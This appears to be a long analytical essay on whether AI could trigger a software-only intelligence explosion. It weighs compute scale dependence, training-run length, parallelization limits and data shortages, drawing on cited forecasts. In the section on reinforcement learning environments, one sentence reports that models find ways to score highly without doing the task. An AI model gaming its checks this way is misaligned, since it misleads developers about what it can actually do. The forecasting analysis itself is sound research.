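Better algorithms bring a hundredfold gain under the first formula but none under the second, so under the second a software-only explosion is impossible. Once those algorithms exist, though, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold under the second formula. AI researchers could therefore build up a store of methods that became useful only when new chips arrived, so scale dependence would delay the gains and make them more sudden.

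The real record lies between the two formulas. A scale-dependent method can still be valuable at a fixed scale, so the 88% figure is not the share of progress that would have disappeared without growing compute. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the methods of the next six years would still have produced a gain of roughly 200-fold. That is 7.6 of the 11.7 doublings in the full 3,360-fold gain, or about two-thirds of the progress. Less would have remained if compute had stopped growing earlier. On the same trend, notable models reached 10^16 operations around 2013, and at that scale only 4.3 doublings remain.

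This suggests a rough correction to r, the returns to software research. Estimates from past data overstate r if part of the efficiency gain came from growing compute. The highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.9 for language models, would fall to about 1.2 with compute frozen at the 2017 level, which is still above the threshold for acceleration. With compute frozen at the 2013 level, it would fall below the threshold, to about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's median already includes a deduction of similar size, so applying the correction to it would count the effect of compute twice.

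Davidson has since argued that the distortion is small if companies measure progress the way he thinks they do. In his example, the company should use its 2026 methods to train a model with only the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. If the company measured every few months against its own latest methods, the gap between the measured and true gains would be even smaller, because compute grows little between measurements.

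His reasoning about baselines is sound, but the adjustment may still matter. Even with his invented numbers, the yearly growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Published estimates of r also tend to rely on long historical series, where the baseline is old and the distortion larger. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed for the corrected calculation.

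### Finding methods that work only at scale

A fixed stock of chips could also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover, because small tests underestimate their benefits. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may make small models worse.

Their two main cases differ in whether small tests would have revealed the gain. In the smallest comparison, the modern transformer was already almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM, so a team with very little compute would have had good reason to adopt it. The Chinchilla rule would have looked worthless at the scale of 2017. The transformer's gain was the larger of the two, and its visibility in small tests fits Barnett's finding that half of the innovations in two leading models would have been possible with little compute.

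### Would researchers look for different methods?

Another possible explanation for the historical pattern, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. We don't already know which designs would lead to superintelligence if we had enough chips, perhaps because nobody has a reason to look for methods that are too big to run, or a way to check that they work. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to improve small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change.

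On this view, the record shows which methods people wanted but provides little evidence about which ones exist. The ablation experiments may be biased in the same way, because they tested components that had become standard in large models and so could easily have missed methods that are useful only in small ones.

Models trained with less compute have improved very quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. By this measure, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year, or by half every two months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones within a year.

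But these developers are catching up with models that already exist. They can copy designs that others have tested and train on text that a larger model wrote. A frontier AI company whose compute was frozen would have no larger model to learn from. Benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Fogelson and colleagues show that a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100%, provided that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms and hardware. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. Two models with similar test scores may therefore differ greatly in how much AI research they can do.

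There is also some evidence against the reply. Academic researchers have had small budgets and strong incentives to use them well for many years, yet measured progress at small scale has been slow. However, there have been far fewer of them than the millions of AI researchers a company might run. Directed technical change is a good reason to doubt that scale dependence would stop progress altogether, but nobody has shown that the methods for small runs would be as good, or how long they would take to find.

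### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used "considerably less", and the count includes reinforcement learning, as a LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

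The first two statements support the case for a software-only explosion. If record-setting models don't need record-setting training runs, training compute can't be as strict a limit as it is in the second formula. By March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). More than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

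Kaplan's comparison of individual models also shows large gains without better pretraining. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the scores on a capability index, the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
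| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on this index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 raises a similar index, the ECI, by about 6.5 points. If the same holds here, the 10-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet is equivalent to using almost 5 times the training compute, and the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is equivalent to using about 30 times. Gundlach and colleagues measured only pretraining, so their results don't cover these gains. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, and its benefits may depend on scale too. Companies have published little about this.

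The statement about 10^26 operations is also weaker evidence than it appears. It sets an upper limit but gives no growth rate. Anthropic's typical run could have grown more than fourfold, from 2 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^25, and stayed below that limit. The statement also covers only "most" models, which may not include the most capable ones, as a reply to the LessWrong post points out. If a few very large models helped train the smaller ones, the small training runs would still have depended on large ones.

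Kaplan's remark about compute as a research resource mainly supports the skeptics' argument about experiments. A company can keep its final training runs small and still need a growing number of chips to work out which methods to use in them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of it goes to serving customers. Still, Anthropic found its better methods while its compute was growing rapidly, so its record can't show how quickly it would have found them with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic could at least measure how much those methods depend on larger training runs by training a model with its 2026 methods at its 2025 scale, as Davidson proposes.

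## Does the length of training runs limit the pace?

Elapsed time is a separate constraint from compute. A training run can use little compute and still take months. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but it may have to wait just as long for each result.

Training runs take time partly because the training program has to adjust the weights one step at a time. A run of a million four-second steps takes 46 days. More chips can shorten each step, but only until the chips spend most of it waiting for data from one another. Reinforcement learning adds a further delay, because the model has to finish attempting a task before the program can use the attempt to update the weights. If each attempt takes ten hours and training needs 100 rounds of attempts, the rounds take about six weeks, however many attempts the model makes in each. Developers can save some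 of this time by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

Research is sequential too. One experiment often determines what the next should test, and a better model can't help with research until its training is finished.

### How long do runs take?

Companies rarely publish how long their training runs take. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimated that a leading model took about three months to train and that one to two years passed between frontier releases. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

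Even less information is available about the length of reinforcement learning runs. Eth and Davidson wrote in their 2025 Forethought paper that the stages after pretraining were much shorter than pretraining but seemed to be getting longer. Release dates give a rough idea of how long these stages take. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same pretraining loss, came out four months apart.

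New models now appear more often than Davidson's estimate suggests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan's charts include unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a much lower pretraining loss. A company can start one run before another ends, so the short gaps between models don't mean Anthropic's runs take only a month or two.

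OpenAI's pretrained models have also started improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 models OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs, better data or better methods could each explain the change, and the time that training takes didn't prevent it.

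### Four generations a year

If a training run takes three months, and each model must be finished before it can help design the next, a company gets at most four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers think. Starting a new run every month would produce twelve models a year, but a model that begins training in March can't benefit from one that began in February and finishes in May.

Whether four generations are enough depends on how much progress is needed. At the recent pace, software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. To fit three years of that progress into one, each of the four generations would have to be 4 times as efficient as the last. To fit ten years of progress into one, each would have to be about 100 times as efficient, and the existing models would have to produce that improvement in three months. Three-month runs are therefore a modest obstacle to a threefold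 speedup but a serious obstacle to a tenfold one.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studied the effect of such delays mathematically. In his model, a small gain in AI's research ability grows or shrinks as it passes from one development cycle to the next. Whether it grows depends on a reproduction number, R (not the same as r), which compares how strongly better AI improves later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify if R is above 1. The length of the cycle, τ, doesn't affect this threshold, but the growth rate of a gain can never exceed

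ln(R)/τ,

however much research the company does. With R = 2 and a cycle of half a year, a gain can at most quadruple in a year. With a cycle of one month, it could grow about 4,000-fold. Burtsev chose half a year as a plausible value and notes that existing data don't reveal the strength of the feedback, so the model can't predict dates. It does support treating long cycles as something that slows an explosion, since they leave the threshold unchanged.

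### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Training runs don't have to stay three months long. A company can use a better algorithm to train a more capable model in the same time, an equally capable one in less time, or a somewhat more capable one in somewhat less time. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold efficiency gain cuts the run to a third of its length, and the remaining factor of ten goes toward a more powerful model.

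Suppose that every generation brings a ninefold gain and the company uses a factor of three for speed and three for capability. The stock of chips stays the same:

| Run | Length | Total training time so far | Efficiency needed, compared with the first run | Effective compute, compared with the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 days | 90 days | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 30 days | 120 days | 9 times | 3 times |
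| Third | 10 days | 130 days | 81 times | 9 times |
| Fourth | 3.3 days | 133 days | 729 times | 27 times |
| Fifth | 1.1 days | 134 days | 6,561 times | 81 times |

If the first run takes 90 days and each later run takes a third as long as the one before, the total approaches 90 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 135 days, no matter how many runs follow. So a first run of three months doesn't by itself limit a company to four generations a year.

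But the table counts only training time, not the time needed to find the improvements. If researchers look for the next improvement while the current model trains, they have 90 days for the first ninefold gain, 30 for the second and 10 for the third. At the recent pace, a ninefold gain takes about 14 months, so even the first would have to come almost five times as fast. By day 130, software would need to be 729 times as efficient as at the start. The compute needed to match GPT-2 took seven years to fall by about that factor.

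Research would also have to triple in speed with each generation, although each new model has only three times the effective compute of the last. This matches a case Davidson calls very aggressive, in which one doubling of software doubles the pace of research. His own rough estimate was that it takes five doublings. In that case, a threefold gain in effective compute speeds up research by only about 25%. The time to find each ninefold gain would shrink from 90 days to 72 and then 58, and the searches would take about 15 months in total.

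While a gain is being used to shorten training runs, it can't be used to train a more capable model. After the fifth run, the company could use the whole 6,561-fold gain to train a better model, but that run would take 90 days again.

A method that lets a network learn in fewer steps shortens the training run directly, but one that reduces the computation per step helps only if the chips can also finish each step sooner. Davidson assumes they can, and warns that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay.

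Large efficiency gains could make training runs much shorter. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, which develops AI for programming, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. On a fixed set of chips, the same gain could cut a 90-day run to less than two days. However, Magic compared itself with an open model and combined improvements built up over time, so its result is weak evidence that AI researchers could find another gain of that size within days.

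### How much delay does retraining add?

Davidson's general argument doesn't depend on a ninefold gain. If software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, a company needs a sixth doubling to also halve the length of its training runs. By his estimate, acceleration then takes about 20% longer. In the very aggressive case, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, a much larger delay. The median values in Davidson and Houlden's later simulation imply that research needs about 20 doublings to double its pace, so one more would hardly matter. Retraining is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of an extremely rapid explosion than to forecasts of a more gradual one.

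Davidson also built a simple model of a company that suddenly automates AI research while its training runs are still long. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. The model gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite, a point that real software would never reach:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
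|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Some of the delay occurs because the company in the model moves half of its compute from research to retraining. But the company keeps improving one model with each new method, which is easier than starting from scratch.

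The estimates of 20% and threefold differ mainly in whether companies shorten their runs before AI takes over research. Run lengths were growing in Epoch AI's data, but faster progress gives companies a reason to reverse that trend. A company that starts later can use better methods and chips, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one that begins later and finishes on the same day. If methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, runs longer than 1/g years aren't worthwhile. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so

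g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4.

This gives a limit of 8.6 months, which Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach around 2027. With Ho's newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, the limit is 4.6 months. If software progress were ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the limit would be about one month. The calculation assumes that companies can't adopt better methods partway through a run.

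As runs get shorter, other delays make up more of the cycle. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In the 135-day sequence, six weeks is less than half the length of the 90-day run but almost as long as all the later runs combined.

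### Improvements without a new pretraining run

Many improvements don't require a new pretrained network. oaoage gives the pretraining loss of both GPT-4o and o1 as about 0.904, yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. By the same rough conversion as before, that gap corresponds to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Since pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, the later stages of training probably account for most of the gap.

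Eth and Davidson list other ways to improve AI without training a new model from scratch, such as better prompts, better supporting software and changes to parts of an existing network. They cite an analysis in which a single improvement after pretraining often raised performance in a particular area as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. More efficient inference also lets a company run more AI researchers immediately. Davidson thinks improvements like these could allow a very fast explosion even if training a new model still takes months.

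It is unclear how far a company could get with one pretrained network. Reinforcement learning also takes time, especially on long tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept investing in better pretraining, presumably because they expect gains they can't get as cheaply in other ways.

### Why more researchers can't always save time

Suppose a project consists of ten experiments that take a week each, and every result determines which of three possible experiments should come next. Run one after another, the experiments take ten weeks. A company with enough chips could run every possible branch at once and finish in a week, but it would need almost 30,000 experiments to do so. Researchers who predict results well could skip most of the branches, but adding researchers who can't would not shorten the project.

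In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that economic models of an intelligence explosion overlook this limit. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought simulation, for example, allows for diminishing returns to parallel labor, but every doubling of the workforce still raises the pace by the same percentage, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test several rounds of changes.

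His model therefore adds "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology).

Research inputs include labor and compute. Anthropic's agent teams are an example of parallelization technology because they let one project make good use of more agents at once. An accurate simulator of a factory would be another example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at the same time.

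What matters is how quickly this ceiling rises. With r = 1.4, each doubling of software takes about 1.64 times as much work as the last, and the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Once the ceiling limits research, the possible outcomes are:

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 82% | Explosion at the speed that conventional models predict |
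| 1.8 times | 91% | Slower explosion |
| 1.64 times | 100% | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rose even more slowly, progress would slow down. So an r above 1 is necessary but no longer sufficient for a software-only explosion in this model. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, but millions of AI researchers could appear much more suddenly, so past estimates of r can't settle whether an explosion would happen.

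AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. He shares Lambert's worry that copies of the same model have similar ideas, though he thinks developers could eventually make them more diverse than humans.

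He concludes that these limits could delay or prevent an explosion, but won't necessarily do either. The important quantity is how fast the ceiling rises, which he says researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the ceiling.

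Trammell's ceiling limits how much research can happen at once. Better judgment could still reduce the number of steps the research takes, and faster thinking could shorten some of them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so extra copies of an agent don't help produce them. Yet an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days.

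Faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments. A project that alternates between a day of thinking and a day of testing for 50 rounds takes 100 days. Thinking 100 times as fast reduces that to 50.5 days. To go much faster, researchers would have to use smaller models or faster chips, or stop each test as soon as the answer is clear.

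## What happens when human-written data run short?

Smaller models and faster chips shorten experiments, but a model still needs data to learn from. So far that data has mostly been text that people wrote for other people, and the supply of such text grows much more slowly than companies' computing power.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson separates the kinds of shortage that skeptics have in mind. Developers may lack quantity, meaning more data of a kind they already have, such as encyclopedia articles. They may lack quality, meaning data that teach the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Or they may lack coverage, meaning data about skills that the existing data leave out, such as operating factory machines. A company could have more text than it can use and still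 have almost none that shows how a good researcher chooses the next experiment.

### How much public text is there?

The best-known estimate of how much human-written text is available comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text on each. At about four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

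Much of this text is junk, and they assumed that developers could use only 10–40% of it without making the model noticeably worse. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, but it gains less each time, so they assumed that repetition could enlarge the stock at most fivefold. After both adjustments, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in Epoch AI's summary.

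The Chinchilla rule gives a rough idea of how fast companies would use this up. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C = 6·N·D, where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20, and

D = √(20·C/6).

Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the text that leading models need is growing by a factor of 2 to 2.2 a year.

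Developers who "overtrain" small models to save inference compute need even more text. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes, which takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. Patel and Han estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models are overtrained by up to a factor of 100.

| Training compute | Tokens under the rule | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
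|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 6 trillion | 13 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10^26 operations | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10^27 operations | 58 trillion | 129 trillion | 577 trillion |
| 10^28 operations | 183 trillion | 408 trillion | 1,826 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues combined this rule with the historical trend, in which the largest datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year to around 10 trillion tokens. They forecast that companies would be using the entire effective stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if they overtrained their models fivefold.

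Other human data would postpone the shortage only a little, because demand doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Using that data would delay the shortage by a year and a half and seriously compromise people's privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Even so, the forecasters expected AI progress to continue, because they thought developers would probably learn to use data more efficiently or generate their own.

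### Where the forecast stands at the end of 2026

The period in which human-written data were forecast to run out has begun, but the datasets that companies disclose are much smaller than the stock of such data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Two years later, DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion, an increase of about 1.5-fold a year. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the figure would have passed 80 trillion.

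The leading American companies don't publish such figures. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which requires at most 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. If Anthropic overtrained them by a factor of 100, they could have needed up to 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the effective stock. It is therefore hard to tell how close the most advanced models are to exhausting the stock.

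Developers have also become choosier about training data. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek focused on multilingual text, scientific papers and technical reports, added examples of agents at work partway through training, and filtered out automatically generated web pages. DeepSeek also licenses data from other organizations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of their compute. Generating data took more than a third of the compute for the open Olmo 3 models.

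Pretraining has not stalled so far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist released loss figures that have been falling seven times as fast as before since early this year. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so adding more code to the training data could account for some of the improvement. But a general shortage of data should have made such an acceleration less likely.

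### Was algorithmic progress mostly better data?

A shortage of good data could weaken the case for a software-only explosion more than a shortage of text would. The usual estimates of "algorithmic progress" include gains from better data, and Epoch AI concedes that the term is probably "a bit of a misnomer".

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for a large share of algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge credits almost all of the difference to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that developers test. Llama 2 would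 probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those.

If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress is better preparation for tests. Lambert made a similar point in *State of play of AI progress*, which says that companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that look almost identical to popular benchmarks. Millidge also took the need for so much expert material as a sign that models still lacked the core ability to learn, and this moved him slightly toward expecting general AI later.

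He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han have since run a small version of this test. They took seven model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations using at most 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

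The two gains overlap. Their product is 44, but upgrading both at once improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Still, data account for about two-thirds of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. If that share held at the frontier and data stopped improving, the highest central estimate of r, 1.9 for language models, would drop to about 0.65, well below the threshold for acceleration. This is the most damaging form of the data objection because it would prevent a software-only explosion, while most other forms would only delay or slow one.

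Both assumptions are doubtful. The experiment used ten million times less compute than a run of 10^26 operations. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, than for large ones. They also think better designs helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test on small models can't measure that benefit. The study also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

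Data may also keep improving. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out to Patel and Han that an automated researcher could easily test ways of selecting text by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. AI might therefore speed up this part of research more than most. But filtering a fixed archive can't keep producing better data forever, and most of the collections in the experiment were subsets of a single web archive, Common Crawl.

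Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho's 2024 study described most algorithmic progress as "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods have the same effect as more data. If so, better methods would relieve the shortage. But it is hard to tell from the usual estimates whether models learned more from each token or were trained on better tokens.

### The cost of making new tasks

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text but needs a supply of tasks. A reinforcement learning environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and a program that checks the answer. People still do much of the work of building good environments.

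Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out how much a company should be willing to pay for each task. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments, so it has an interest in the answer. They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, that the model would make 64 attempts at each task, and that the compute was worth $15 per million tokens, the price of using xAI's model Grok 4:

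500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480.

If the company uses each task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on compute per task. Buying a poor task for $100 to save money would then waste much more in compute than it saved. Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

Actual prices seem to have been somewhat lower. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers, several of whom put the usual range at $200 to $2,000 per task. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that website replicas cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write*, a later conversation, the speakers said that companies end up wanting large numbers of cheaper environments because reinforcement learning needs so many. The original calculation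 also used a retail price for compute, which includes the seller's margin.

At these prices, the supply of suitably hard tasks is a tighter limit than money. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. But each generation of models needs new, harder tasks, because training works by comparing successful and failed attempts, and a task that the model always passes or always fails provides nothing to compare. People whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

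The model also learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before the attempt is scored as a success or failure, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and averages about 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2% of the time.

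Suppliers disagree about where human labor is scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire, and that anyone who expands too quickly will "just produce slop". A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed thought experts weren't so hard to find, and that the main difficulty was managing them and checking their work. The checks take many rounds of revision because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task. If the founder is right, the bottleneck should ease as models improve, because AI could take over more of the management and checking. The shortage McIntyre describes would last until AI matched the experts themselves.

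### Can models learn from text that models wrote?

At about 10^13 tokens a day, OpenAI's models could produce as many tokens in a month as there are in the effective stock of public text. It is unclear whether another model would learn anything from them.

Training models on the output of earlier ones can make them worse, because rare facts get lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model reproduces such frequencies perfectly. Developers then train the next model only on 10,000 documents that this one wrote. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%, in which case no later model in the series can learn it. If each new model is trained the same way, the chance that the fact has disappeared after five generations is 73%. Common facts survive, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

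Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that found this kind of decline. In work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2023), models trained repeatedly on model output produced increasingly homogeneous and unrealistic text. Other studies found that repeated training on artificial data brought diminishing or even negative returns, and that performance improved less with scale.

Keeping human text in the mixture largely prevents the problem. In the example above, the fact can't disappear if the original documents stay in the training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models held up when each generation's output was added to the human text instead of replacing it. So the web's growing share of machine-written text need not ruin future models if developers keep the older human text. But keeping that text only preserves what people already wrote down. A company that wants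 its model to surpass its sources needs a way to tell which of the model's outputs are better than the human examples.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check artificial training data automatically. A model can write a million solutions, and the developer can keep those that a program confirms as correct. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on artificial data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, in a game whose rules automatically determine the winner. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the solutions can't have been in their training data. Villalobos and colleagues were less sure that artificial data would work as well where nobody can easily check the output. Much of AI research is only partly checkable, since a program can check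 whether a change lowered a model's loss but not whether the change was worth trying.

### Data about how to do research

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks gaps in what the data cover will slow an explosion. He told Transformer that AI needs data to master AI research in the first place. That work includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects, and developing a sense of which ideas are promising. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so AI may have no examples to learn from, however much it could learn from each one.

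Companies could record people at work, but Reed expects this to take a long time. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could begin. He expects their first attempt to fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks many such delays would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

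Reed also doubts that an automated researcher would be good at inventing fundamentally different ways of building AI. It would have learned today's methods from a vast literature, but nothing comparable would exist for a method that nobody had tried. Not all of his examples apply to a software-only explosion, however, because an AI that improves algorithms on existing chips doesn't need to learn how TSMC manufactures them.

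### Davidson's reply

Davidson looked for a data bottleneck strong enough to stop an intelligence explosion and didn't find one. He divides the future into three phases: AI first reaches human level in AI research, then improves its own software very quickly, and finally learns to do the jobs in the rest of the economy. A data shortage that matters in one phase may not matter in another.

He begins with the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. But in his scenario, AI researchers first develop a learning algorithm that needs far less data to master something new. After that, a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a job.

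The skeptic can answer that an algorithm developed on computer tasks may not work on other tasks. Davidson replies that trained models generalize poorly but learning algorithms generalize well. A model trained to predict text can't label images, but the transformer design works for text, images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. These successes were chosen after the fact and don't show how many algorithms failed to transfer. But an AI company could test whether an algorithm transfers while developing it, and evolution involved no such test.

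Davidson argues that a software-only explosion doesn't require more data. Better software reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The square-root rule supports this argument, because demand for text grows only as fast as training compute allows. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can't keep multiplying the number of tokens it trains its models on. Scale-dependent gains remain a problem, but he rightly attributes that problem to a shortage of compute.

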